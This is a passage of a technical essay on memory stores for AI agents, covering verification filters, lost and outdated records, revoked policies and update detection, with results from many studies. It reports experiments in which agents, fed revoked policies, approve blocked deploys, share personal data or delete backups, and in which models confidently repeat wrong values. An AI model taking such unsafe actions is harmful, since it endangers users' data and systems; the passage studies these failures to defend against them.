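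On 41 facts from a different set of conversations, the same check admitted 38 true facts and 22 false ones. Speakers in those conversations state facts about themselves outright, such as how long they have worked as a nurse. Zhang and Li's prompt asks for explicit support, and they attribute the heavier loss on LoCoMo to facts that speakers only imply or spread over many turns. Both samples are small, but the loss is unlikely to be random, because it falls on facts that people never put into one clear sentence.

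### From lost records to lost questions

A question that needs several records is more fragile than any one of them. Suppose a check keeps each sound record with probability *r*, independently of the others. A question that needs *n* records is still answerable only if all *n* survive:

*P*(answerable) = *r*ⁿ

| Share of sound records kept | 1 record needed | 2 records | 3 records | 5 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
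| 97.1% (Gemma, wider history) | 97% | 94% | 92% | 86% |
| 90.4% (Qwen, citations only) | 90% | 82% | 74% | 60% |
| 83.7% (Gemma, citations only) | 84% | 70% | 59% | 41% |
| 58% (ConsistencyGate, LoCoMo facts) | 58% | 34% | 20% | 7% |

A check that keeps 90.4% of sound records makes about a quarter of questions that need three records unanswerable. The actual share may be higher, because the search can also miss records that pass the check.

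Records do not survive independently, but this has a limited effect on the result. If a question needs three records and each has a 9.6% chance of rejection, the chance of losing at least one is between 9.6% and 28.8%. The share of answerable questions is therefore between 71% and 90%, however the records are related, and it reaches 90% if all three always pass or fail together.

Records differ in their chance of being kept, and using the average for all of them is a more serious error. With citations only, Gemma kept 58% of the 112 sound records whose citations were incomplete. For its overall figure to be 83.7%, it must have kept about 98% of the other 201. Three records with incomplete citations would all be kept only 20% of the time, compared with 94% for three of the others. Some questions are therefore much more likely to fail than the average implies. Questions about how a decision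 came about will fail most often if they tend to rely on records that combine scattered remarks.

Duplication makes a fact less likely to be lost. If a store has two records of the same fact, each with a 90.4% chance of passing independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.096², or 99%. This may be why Zhang and Li saw little damage on unaltered LoCoMo conversations. Their check admitted only about 60% of new facts, but the F1 score of the answers fell by 0.4 points, from 27.1 to 26.7, whereas random rejection at a similar rate lowered it to 22.7. With Llama 4 Scout as the checker, the loss was larger, from 23.9 to 20.2. Similarly, Zang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory*, found across 11 models that answers improved and then levelled off as memory took in more of the source material.

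The deployment assistant has no such duplicates. Half of the records it needs survive, so the formula predicts an average coverage of 44% over its three one-record questions and one two-record question. Actual coverage is 25%, because two of the questions depend on the same missing record.

### Is a gap better than an error?

*Memory Is a Derivation* also compares the effects of missing and distorted records. The researchers made a single record in the reader's prompt correct, distorted or absent, and kept the rest the same.

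| Reader | Rise in failures with a distorted record (points) | Rise in failures with no record (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 93.0 | 99.5 |
| Qwen | 83.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama | 92.2 | 94.9 |

On these numbers, a missing record is at least as bad as a distorted one. However, the columns come from different questions. The researchers tested the distorted record with a question whose answer the distortion changes, and the missing record with a question that only this record could answer, which makes failure close to inevitable. The experiment also used just 39 pairs of records.

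More important, missing records and distorted records lead to different kinds of failure. The researchers used only readers that recognized when a record was absent at least 80% of the time, so most of the failures in the last column were presumably admissions that memory held no answer, whereas a distorted record led the reader to assert something wrong. If the reader is answering a person who can look elsewhere, the admission is clearly better.

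The difference between a wrong record and a missing one matters more once an agent acts on what it remembers. An agent that believes a branch of a code repository is unprotected may overwrite other people's work there, while an agent with no record of the branch's status can look it up. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on 150 executable tasks with the decisive record correct, missing or corrupted. The agent behaved correctly in 80.7% of cases with the correct record, 45.3% with none and 38.7% with the corrupted one. Removing a corrupted record therefore recovered less than a sixth of the lost performance, because the agent still lacked information it needed.

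Whether a model responds cautiously to a gap in its memory depends on the model and on whether it can decline to answer. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, gave eight models a memory that kept a wrong total but had dropped the list of items behind it, and told them where the mistake was. Four of the eight confidently repeated the wrong total. With an empty memory, the models abstained. The OpenAI and Anthropic models abstained in both cases when the answer format allowed it, but when they had to fill in a required field with no way to decline, they gave the wrong value 72% to 100% of the time.

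Kwon found the same dependence when testing agents on τ-bench, a benchmark in which they handle customer requests with tools. When the agents had a tool to pass the case to a person, the strongest models took the wrong action at most 7% of the time, while the open models and GPT-4o-mini did so 78% to 96% of the time. Without that tool, three of the four strongest models also took the wrong action, and only Claude Opus 4.8 refused.

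An empty memory can also be unsafe. In another of Kwon's tasks, models with no record of the shots they had already fired repeated one between 77% and 91% of the time and never abstained. Nothing in the prompt indicated that they had forgotten something. An agent that loses the record of a payment could likewise pay twice.

The deployment assistant has a similar problem with the reviewer question. Under the verified-only rule, the software withholds record 2 but returns record 1, so the assistant sees a relevant, verified answer and no sign that anything is missing. To prompt caution, the software would have to indicate that it had withheld a matching record.

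A missing fact is therefore often less harmful than a false one, but how much less varies, and that difference determines whether a check is worthwhile. Given only the citations, Qwen discards 2.5 sound records for every unsupported one it removes. If the agent is equally likely to need any of them, the check is worthwhile only when a bad record does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a missing one. Given the wider history, Gemma discards one sound record for every two unsupported ones, so its check is worthwhile even when a bad record does only slightly more than half as much harm as a missing one. Either check could be worth having for a record of how many people must approve a deploy. For the maintenance window, where a wrong answer and no answer both cause a short delay, Qwen's check would do more harm than good.

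### Keeping the result as a label

A store can keep the checker's result with the record instead of discarding it after one use. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system built on this idea. The system stores lessons from an agent's tasks, such as how to use a tool or which mistake to avoid, so the paper's results may not carry over to facts from conversations.

After each task, a language model scores the attempt from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether the agent finished the task, whether the evidence backs the result, whether the steps were valid, and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. MemGuard converts each score *v* to a number between 0 and 1 and averages the four to get a reward *R*:

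*R* = ¼ Σ (*v* − 1) / 4

If the model gives probabilities for the possible scores, MemGuard uses the expected value instead of a single score. Borderline cases get up to two more reviews, one focused on the evidence and one on the risks. Each record then has a reward, a confidence value, the time of the check and a label of "verified success", "verified fail" or "uncertain".

In one example, an agent filtered a table on a website, edited the first row and saw a confirmation message, but never checked that it was the right row. Scores of 3, 3, 3 and 2 give a reward of about 0.44, and a plain filter would discard the lesson. MemGuard turns it into a provisional warning to check the row's identity before editing.

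| Status | Which records have it | Can the reader receive them? |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional | Those with an uncertain or low-confidence result | No |
| Active | Those with a reward of at least 0.70 and a confidence of at least 0.60 | Yes |
| Summary | Condensed versions of several successful records | Yes, if selected |
| Archived | Weak, outdated or replaced records | No |
| Failure guard | Lessons from failures, worded as warnings | Yes, if relevant and above a stricter confidence threshold |

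MemGuard is a refinement of verified-only retrieval because it still applies a hard filter. Provisional records stay in the store but don't reach the reader. The label also affects how the records that pass are ranked. In the ranking score, relevance has a weight of 0.40 and verified quality 0.25, and a risky verification result can subtract up to 0.30.

Wang and colleagues compared MemGuard with a version that uses the same checker once, to filter records at admission. They also tested ReasoningBank, an earlier system that stores lessons from both successes and failures without this filter. The table averages their results over four models, two from Qwen 3.5 and two from Gemini 3, with five runs each.

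| Success (%) | No memory | ReasoningBank | Filter only | MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 58.3 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 65.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software issues) | 74.0 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| WebArena (website tasks) | 43.2 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 55.6 |
| Mind2Web (steps on websites) | 39.7 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 48.0 |

The filter alone did better than ReasoningBank in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.6 points on average. This is good evidence that filtering can help, at least for lessons from tasks, where many failed attempts look like useful experience. MemGuard beat the filter alone in all 16 combinations, by 1.1 to 6.4 points, and by 2.5 on average.

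The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because MemGuard also merges duplicates, resolves conflicts, archives old records and adds warnings. When the researchers removed those maintenance steps for the larger Qwen model, success fell by 3.7 to 6.4 points. When they ranked records by similarity of meaning alone, ignoring verified quality and conflicts, it fell by 4.0 to 8.3 points. Both the maintenance and the use of the label in ranking seem to matter.

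The extra work adds little overhead. MemGuard uses 4,000 to 5,800 tokens per task for checking and upkeep, compared with 2,600 to 3,400 for the filter, and its store takes up about 3 megabytes instead of 2. But its agents need fewer steps, so in total it uses 400 to 1,700 fewer tokens per task than the filter and finishes 1 to 6 seconds sooner. Compared with having no memory, MemGuard adds 1,000 to 2,500 tokens and 5 to 15 seconds per task.

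Labels also limit the damage from a bad check. In an audit of 800 decisions, the checker wrongly accepted 60 attempts and wrongly rejected or doubted 64. MemGuard kept 38 of the 60 out of active memory. The agent later retrieved 18 of the other 22 and acted on 12, and 6 were linked to failed tasks. When Wang and colleagues deliberately corrupted 30% of the labels, MemGuard lost up to 2.6 points less than the filter did. They did not trace the 64 wrongly rejected or doubted attempts in the same way, so it is unclear how much useful experience the labels saved, which is the figure that matters most for the problem of lost records.

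A simpler design would send every record to the reader with its label attached, but the reader may not act on the label. *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) tested whether a model lets a memory from one part of a user's life affect an unrelated answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed in 42.5% of 200 cases when each memory came with a note assessing how it might influence the answer and the model was told to acknowledge such memories without adopting them. Failures fell to 25.0% when software used the same assessments to leave out the low-scoring memories. In Kwon's access-control experiments, the reader also could not be relied on to apply the "unverified" notes.

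Liu and Ding also make the decision again for each question. A record that the user has owned bitcoin since 2013 is useful when the user asks how to buy some, but it is not evidence that bitcoin is a good investment now. On 1,200 test questions, one version of their method cut failures from 46.2% to 37.4%. The stricter selection also raised the share of cases in which the model ignored a preference it should have used, from 14.7% to 20.0%.

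## Why verified records go out of date

MemGuard stores the time of each check next to its result. The time matters because a check shows only that a statement was right when it was checked. The fifth premise behind verified-only retrieval, that a passed check stays valid, therefore depends on how quickly facts change and whether those changes reach the store. Record 1, for example, still has its "verified" mark from March, although the team changed the rule in September.

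### How quickly facts change

The simplest model gives every fact the same chance of changing each month, whatever its age. If λ is the monthly rate of change, the share of checked facts that still hold after *t* months is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*)

With a rate of 0.1 a month, about 55% of facts still hold after six months, since e^(−0.6) is 0.55.

| Rate of change per month | Still right after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
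|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 94% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 55% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 5% | 0.2% |

At the middle rate, if every record in a store is correct on the day of the check, 13.5% are outdated about six weeks later. That equals the share of unsupported records that the most effective check in *Memory Is a Derivation* left in the store. When facts change this quickly, how long ago the records were checked soon matters more than how good the check was.

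Different kinds of facts go out of date at very different rates. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) tracked 11,157 facts through the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles and recorded when a meaningfully different version replaced each one.

| Part of the article | Facts | Share replaced | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | 1,696 | 92% | 43 days |
| Section summary | 8,601 | 65% | 93 days |
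| Field in the summary box | 325 | 37% | 10 years |
| Category | 535 | 0% | 20 years |

The order of the rows is more informative than the numbers. Karhade's software detected replacements by comparing embeddings, so it could count an edit as a replacement even if an editor had reworded an opening sentence without changing its meaning much. No category was replaced, so the 20 years is only how long the categories had been observed.

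To describe such data, Karhade uses the Weibull distribution, which adds a second parameter to the simple model:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/τ)^κ)

Here τ sets the time scale, and κ determines whether the risk of change rises or falls with age. When κ is 1, the formula reduces to the simple model with λ = 1/τ. When κ is below 1, the longer a fact has lasted, the less likely it is to change soon. Karhade's estimates of κ for the Wikipedia facts lie between 0.17 and 0.70. At 0.5, a fact that has held for four months is half as likely to change tomorrow as one that has held for one month. Part of this pattern may come from grouping facts that change at different rates. The fast-changing ones drop out early, so the average risk among the remaining facts falls even if no single fact becomes more stable with age.

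A team might respond by giving every verified record the same expiry date, or by ranking all records lower as they age. Karhade tested a uniform penalty for age on 200 questions about an artificial store, using a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when current facts rank near the top. The score was 0.274 when the software ignored age and 0.015 with the uniform penalty, which ranked permanent facts too low because they were old. Separate rates for each kind of fact brought the score back to between 0.241 and 0.260, which was no better than ignoring age. Knowing how long a kind of fact usually lasts may help a team decide which records to check again, but it isn't enough to identify which particular fact has changed.

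### Corrections that wait for approval

Often the store has the new value, but a verified-only filter keeps returning the old one until somebody has checked the new one, as with the reviewer rule. Without the filter, the reader would at least receive both. Showing both with their labels may not help much, because "verified" on the old rule and "unverified" on the new one would steer the reader towards the wrong answer.

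The length of the approval process determines how often this happens. Suppose a fact changes at random, every *T* days on average, and the team takes *d* days to approve each change. The store provides an outdated value whenever the fact has changed within the last *d* days, so the share of time it does so is

*P*(stale) = 1 − e^(−*d*/*T*)

A fact that changes every 90 days on average is stale 9.5% of the time if each update is delayed by nine days. If an answer needs three such facts, at least one is stale 26% of the time. If the team instead reviews the whole store once every 90 days, a single fact is stale 37% of the time. The share of wrong answers could be higher than these figures, because people may ask about a rule most often just after it changes.

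These calculations assume that every change reaches the approval queue and that the old record stays in service until somebody approves the new one. A store could instead suspend the old record as soon as a contradicting one arrives. The assistant would then abstain for the nine days in which it would otherwise have given a wrong answer. But anyone who can add an unverified statement could then take a verified rule out of service, by mistake or on purpose.

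No one appears to have published a measurement of how often a verified-only filter returns an old value while its correction awaits approval. The closest experiment is in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), which studies agents that inherit a memory store and can check only some of it. Software writes a memory from a source document on day 31, a newer document replaces that source on day 68, and the agent must make a decision on day 79, when the memory still hasn't been updated. The memory's link to the original document is still accurate, so a filter that requires a known origin would let it through.

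### Revoked policies in five memory systems

Many memory systems keep an old record and mark it as no longer valid. This preserves the history, but it protects the agent only if retrieval takes the mark into account. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether retrieval does so in five systems: Graphiti, Zep (which uses the same engine as Graphiti), mem0, LangMem and cognee.

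They wrote nine scenarios, each with an old policy or instruction that permits a harmful action and a newer policy that forbids it. One scenario is almost the same as the reviewer question. Under its old policy, one reviewer is enough for a deploy, and the unsafe action is to approve a deploy that the new policy would block. Other scenarios involve sending personal data to outside companies, deleting backups and reading card numbers aloud.

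The researchers loaded each pair of policies in two ways. In the direct version, they wrote both policies as records and retired the old one with whatever method the system offers. In the plain-text version, they described the change in ordinary prose and left the system to infer that the new policy had replaced the old one.

| System | Direct version | Plain-text version |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned the old policy, with a visible mark | Recorded the revocation in 4 of 9 scenarios |
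| Zep | Not possible through its interface | Recorded it in 6 of 9, but hid the mark from applications |
| mem0 | Withheld the old policy by default, returned it after a change of setting | Recorded it in none |
| LangMem | Deleted the old policy | Recorded it in none |
| cognee | Deleted the old policy | Recorded it in none |

Three different failures can therefore bring back an old policy:

- **The system never records the revocation.** With plain text, mem0, LangMem and cognee stored both policies and marked neither. The documentation is a poor guide here, since LangMem describes a manager that updates or removes outdated memories, but in the tests it overwrote them only sometimes. Murshed similarly warns that citing a freshness mechanism is not the same as knowing that it runs.
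- **The system records the revocation but hides it.** Zep marks old facts internally and leaves the mark out of everything it returns, so an application has no field to filter on.
- **The mark is visible, but retrieval ignores it.** Graphiti does this by default, and mem0 does it when a developer changes one setting.

Shen and colleagues measured the consequences of the last failure with Graphiti and the altered mem0. They ran nine models, including GPT-5.5, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, through every scenario ten times on both systems. In every combination of scenario and model, an ordinary question retrieved the revoked policy, always as the top result. The researchers suggest that the old policies rank first because they tend to use more absolute wording, such as "must be blocked" where the new one has "are monitored". They wrote the policies themselves, so a real store might rank them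 differently.

In 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%), the agent took the unsafe action. The researchers then tried several defenses.

| Defense | Unsafe actions (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1 |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2 |
| Check on the chosen action afterwards | 18.1 |
| Filter that excludes revoked records | 0 |

The instruction helped little because the agent received only the text of each record, without its date or status, so it couldn't tell which of the two policies had been superseded. The researchers gave the check on the chosen action the text of the revoked policies, an advantage no real deployment would have. The filter acts before the agent reads anything, and with it the agent took no unsafe actions.

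Stronger models were not consistently safer. The rate of unsafe actions ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33%. The scenario mattered more than the model. The agent acted unsafely in 78% of trials in the deploy scenario and 94% in the one about personal data. In the five scenarios where the prompt contained a rule against the unsafe action, the average rate was 12.9%, mostly because of one scenario about deleting backups. No scenario was run both with and without its rule, so the difference doesn't show how much such a rule helps.

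Shen and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that no system enforces revocation by default. When they marked a policy as expired in mem0, mem0 withheld it by default, and none of 810 trials ended in an unsafe action. Changing the setting that withheld it raised the number of unsafe actions in 39 of the 81 combinations of scenario and model and lowered it in none. Because the stored data were identical, this comparison is strong evidence that retrieval causes the unsafe actions.

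A status filter cannot catch a revocation that the system never recorded, and with plain text three of the five systems recorded none. This did less harm than one might expect. Agents took the unsafe action in 44 of 810 trials with cognee and 81 of 810 with Graphiti, compared with 364 of 810 with Zep. The text had described the change, and perhaps the stored records kept enough of that description for the models to work out which policy was current. The models would not have that help if the old and new rules came up months apart in a conversation.

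A verified-only filter can return revoked records that this status filter would exclude. If the store keeps "verified" and "revoked" in separate fields, a policy verified in March and revoked in September is still marked as verified, and a filter that checks only the "verified" field will return it.

### A guard that looks for contradictions

To cover revocations that nobody recorded, Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the agent and the memory system. It first withholds every record that the system has marked as revoked. It then compares the remaining records in pairs and looks for two that concern the same subject but conflict. To judge whether texts *x* and *y* share a subject, it compares their sets of content words, *W*(*x*) and *W*(*y*):

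overlap(*x*, *y*) = |*W*(*x*) ∩ *W*(*y*)| / min(|*W*(*x*)|, |*W*(*y*)|)

Two records conflict if their overlap is at least 0.45 and they contain opposite words, entirely different quantities or a different number of negations. If the dates are known, the guard withholds the older record. Otherwise, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

With plain text, the guard prevented every unsafe action on both versions of mem0, where a status filter had let through 5 and 24 in 810 trials. On Zep, it reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315. Zep splits a policy into several facts and revokes some of them, and the guard caught 4 of the 14 revoked facts that Zep returned. On cognee and Graphiti, agents took slightly more unsafe actions with the guard than without any defense (53 instead of 44 on cognee, and 83 instead of 81 on Graphiti).

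With plain text, the guard also withheld 22 of 132 facts that were still current across the six configurations (five systems, with mem0 counted twice). It withheld no current facts in the direct version. The share withheld with plain text varied widely, with 1 of 36 on Zep, 1 of 14 on Graphiti, 6 of 24 on the altered mem0 and 6 of 15 in the worst configuration.

Two records can share most of their words without concerning the same fact. In the deployment assistant's store, for example, record 3 lists 8443 as the port that "our service" listens on, and record 5 lists 9090 for the billing service. Because the records share most of their content words but have different numbers, the guard would count them as a conflict and withhold the older one, although both are right.

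An early version of the guard did much worse. When it had no dates, it treated the record ranked higher in the search results as newer, even though results are ranked by similarity to the question. On a system that supplied no dates, this guard withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

### Changes that no record states

When someones states a new value outright, retiring the old one is often enough to keep the memory current. *TEPA* (2026), a paper about revoking stale memories, tests a system on 300 questions about facts that later statements explicitly replace. The system answered 89% correctly when it revoked old records and 63% when it didn't. A much simpler program that kept only the latest value of each fact also scored 89%.

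Many changes are only implied by what the agent is told. Suppose a colleague tells the deployment assistant in October that the operations team now has Sundays off. Record 4, which puts the maintenance window on Sunday morning, is probably out of date, even though the message doesn't mention the window. No new record gives a different time, so a store that checks for replacement records won't find one.

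Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict. If *m*new is a new message, *K* is general knowledge about the world and *v*old is a belief from an earlier message, there is an implicit conflict when

*K* ∧ *m*new ⊨ ¬*v*old

and no message has explicitly denied or corrected the old belief. Their benchmark has 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

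For each scenario, the researchers asked the system three questions, 1,200 in total. One is a direct question about whether the old belief still holds. Another is a request based on the old belief, such as one for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides every day". The last is an open request, such as one for a weekly commute plan, with no mention of the cycling or the injury. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time.

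Each pair of figures in the table gives the score for changes to the same attribute, then the score for changes that affect a different attribute.

| System | Direct question (%) | False premise (%) | Open request (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
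| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

The first three rows show language models that read the history directly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of those tested. When asked whether a belief was out of date, it usually answered correctly, but when a question assumed the same belief, it answered in most cases as if the belief were still true. The memory systems all used the older and weaker GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% on its own, so the table doesn't show that memory is worse than a long prompt.

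Some scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot after relentless dry heat. The expected answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a careful assistant might reasonably ask whether the user was traveling.

Retrieval errors explain only part of the failures. LightMem, a memory system, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions but still answered 56% of those incorrectly. For open requests, the failure rate was 79% even when the system had retrieved the new evidence. Much of the problem arose earlier, when the system stored the new message. It looked up the old record in 60.5% of cases but classified only 3.3% of those records as needing an update.

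CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, does more at that step. When a new session arrives, a language model considers the records that the new information might affect, including records about other attributes. It decides whether to keep each one, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. The reader may then base answers about the present only on active records. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, although open requests remained difficult.

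*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) later raised the score further, to 73.6% on all 400 scenarios. In its system, Claude Sonnet 5 drafts an answer from retrieved passages. Other model calls then list what has changed in the user's life and check whether the draft depends on an old value, even one it never mentions. If it does, a model rewrites the answer. The drafts alone scored 39.5%. Sun and He also report 87.9%, but for that result the system saw all three questions about a scenario together, which reveals much of what has changed.

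An auditor that looks for outdated beliefs can also flag beliefs that are still current. In a separate set of 277 cases, the system caught 87.5% of real changes and wrongly declared a fact outdated in at most 5% of each kind of case. However, it rewrote 80% of the answers in cases where nothing had changed, mostly to add a question asking the user for confirmation. A version that rewrote answers only to repair an outdated belief altered 3% of those answers and scored 72.3% on the benchmark.

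Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, report 88.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, but on a different task. They used only scenarios in which a change to one attribute affects another, and recast them as episodes in which an agent leaves a team and returns after the others have changed the shared plans. The same model scored 70.3% on this task with an ordinary static memory. In a smaller comparison using a Qwen model, CUPMem scored 80.6% and TRACE 58.9%, but CUPMem used about two million tokens per episode, four times as many as TRACE. TRACE gave no consistent benefit on another benchmark where messages stated the new values explicitly.

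Neither of these later papers tested the strongest models of late 2026, so how well those models would do is unknown. But the papers' gains came from extra steps for finding the consequences of a change. A check that compares a record with its own source passage has no such step. The record that the user cycles to work would pass, because the user did say so.

### Records derived from a changed fact

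An outdated fact can also remain in records that depend on it. Suppose the deployment assistant used record 1 to write a release checklist, which tells engineers to get one approval. When the team retires record 1, the checklist stays in the store with its own text, date and perhaps its own "verified" mark.

Shen and colleagues measured this effect on Graphiti by saving an agent's decision after it had followed a revoked policy. Other agents then worked on related tasks with the status filter on. The filter removed the revoked policy but not the saved decision, which the store treated as current. When the researchers wrote these decisions into the store as records, 72% of the next agents acted unsafely, as did 83% two tasks later. When they passed the decisions through Graphiti's normal process for new text, the store kept only 43 of 358, and the rates were 7.5% and 12.8%.

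A second agent that reads the same store isn't an independent check on the first. In another experiment without the filter, a reviewing agent separately looked up what the policy required. It also chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent had acted unsafely.

*PACMI* describes a system that traces such effects by storing links between records, such as "supports" and "used by", and following them when a fact changes. In the paper's main example, an agent learns that Hotel X is sold out on January 10. The table shows how the records in this example might be worded.

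| Record | Relation to the news | New state | Ranking adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hotel X has rooms on January 10" | Contradicted by it | Superseded | −0.22 |
| "Hotel X is the best choice for the trip" | Supported by the room record | Needs verification | +0.04 |
| "We decided to stay at Hotel X" | Used the claim about the best choice | Historical only | −0.10 |
| "Hotel Y has rooms on January 10" | None | Active | +0.12 |

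The adjustments apply to questions about the present. For questions about the past, PACMI favors the historical and superseded records. It deletes nothing, so it can still explain why the agent chose Hotel X. The links matter because a system that retired every record similar to the outdated one would also remove the record about Hotel Y, which has almost the same wording, although nothing about Hotel Y has changed.

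PACMI ranks a claim in the middle state, "needs verification", slightly lower but still shows it to the reader. A strict verified-only filter would exclude the claim about Hotel X until somebody had checked it again, even though the hotel may still be the best choice for another date.

PACMI was tested on 300 questions across 100 cases, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing and grading the answers. It made 3 errors. The strongest alternative, which links related notes without tracking whether they are still valid, made 29. The whole difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact. PACMI answered 97% of these correctly, and the alternative answered 71%. A system that rewrote old memories in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because it had overwritten the earlier values.

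Following the links contributed little to this result. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). Removing the separate check for false assumptions in the question lowered accuracy much more, from 99% to 83%. Each case had only six earlier memories and the reader could receive five, so the reader usually saw the news about the hotel regardless of how the system handled the other records. Following links might matter more in a store of thousands of memories.

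The researchers also supplied the links by hand. A real system would have to record the links as it writes each memory or infer them afterwards, and the experiment doesn't show how well either method would work.

### Withdrawing records before rebuilding them

PACMI leaves affected records in the store with a lower rank. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, take a stricter approach in which nothing that depends on a changed source stays in service. Their system handles summaries, saved tool results and learned procedures as well as plain facts. When a source changes, it goes through four steps:

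1. Follow the links from the source to everything derived from it, directly or through other items, and withdraw all of it.
2. Work out which withdrawn items it can rebuild from sources that are still valid.
3. Rebuild the items that are worth the cost.
4. Test each rebuilt item, and return it to service only if it passes and everything it depends on has passed too.

The choice in the third step is an optimization problem. Each item *i* has a value *w*ᵢ and a rebuilding cost *c*ᵢ, and *b* sets how heavily cost counts. With *x*ᵢ equal to 1 for items that the system rebuilds and 0 for the rest, it maximizes

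Σ (*w*ᵢ − *b* *c*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ

on the condition that it rebuilds an item only if it also rebuilds every withdrawn item that the new version needs. A standard graph algorithm finds the exact best choice.

Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems, including mem0 and Zep, after deleting, correcting or migrating a source. The existing systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in service. MemoRepair left none, because it is designed to withdraw every item that the links lead to. The amount it restores is therefore more informative.

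| Event | Rebuilt and returned, ToolBench (%) | Rebuilt and returned, MemoryArena (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Source deleted | 22.4 | 5.1 |
| Source corrected | 45.1 | 33.1 |
| Tool or interface changed | 36.5 | 17.0 |

ToolBench contains records of tool use, and MemoryArena contains long histories with preferences and past events. The percentages cover only the items that the system considered for rebuilding, and even among these, more than half never returned. Rebuilding everything possible would have recovered only slightly more, for instance 48.8% instead of 45.1% after a correction in ToolBench, and would have taken almost twice the resources. Withdrawal causes the same kind of loss as a strict admission check, because some of the items that disappear were probably still right. Zhao and colleagues don't measure how this affects an agent's work. They calculate their task score from how many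 of the items a task uses are missing or stale.

The system has to test rebuilt items thoroughly before republishing them. It passed 88.6% of the items that still relied on outdated information when it checked only their format, 29.8% when it checked only whether they worked on earlier tasks, and none when it ran the complete set of tests.

The guarantee also depends on having nearly every link. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in service, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. One missing link can hide a whole chain of items, because the system never reaches anything beyond it. Few agents record close to 99% of the sources of their summaries and procedures, so in practice this method would probably leave many outdated records in use.

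*MemTX* (2026), which manages an agent's beliefs much as a database manages transactions, has the same limitation. When it revokes a belief, it also revokes the beliefs derived from it and withdraws any summaries until it can rebuild them. It can't repair a derivation that nobody wrote down. It also tracks actions the agent took because of a false belief, but if the agent paid a refund that can't be reversed, the system can only record the mistake.

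## How a store recognises that a new record replaces an old one

MemoRepair and MemTX act after a source has changed, so some other software must first detect the change. When someone states a new value outright, that software must decide whether the new statement and an old record give different values for the same fact. Records 1 and 2 in the deployment assistant's store do, because both give the number of people who must approve a deploy. Records 3 and 5 don't, although Shen and colleagues' guard would treat them as conflicting.

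### Why similarity is not enough

A store usually has an embedding for each record already, so an obvious approach is to treat a new statement as an update whenever its embedding is close enough to an old one's. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) tests this by measuring the cosine similarity of 98 labeled pairs of statements. The examples in the table are invented, and each relates to the record "One reviewer must approve a deploy".

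| How the new statement relates to the old one | Example | Pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats it | "Every release needs sign-off from one reviewer" | 32 | 0.800 |
| Adds detail | "One reviewer, other than the author, must approve a deploy" | 22 | 0.938 |
| Contradicts it | "Two reviewers must approve a deploy" | 22 | 0.812 |
| Concerns something else | "The maintenance window is on Sunday" | 22 | 0.477 |

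Contradictions were slightly closer to the original statements than repetitions were. A new value may change only one word, while someone who repeats a fact often rewords the whole sentence. Even at 0.98, the highest cut-off Yadav lists, five of the 15 pairs that would count as repetitions are not repetitions.

Yadav also reports an AUROC of 0.59, the probability that a random pair of one kind scores higher than a random pair of another, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In the abstract, Yadav presents the figure as comparing contradictions with repetitions, but according to the results section it compares repetitions with all other pairs, including unrelated ones. The class averages are therefore more relevant, but with so few pairs they establish only that the scores of contradictions and repetitions overlap heavily.

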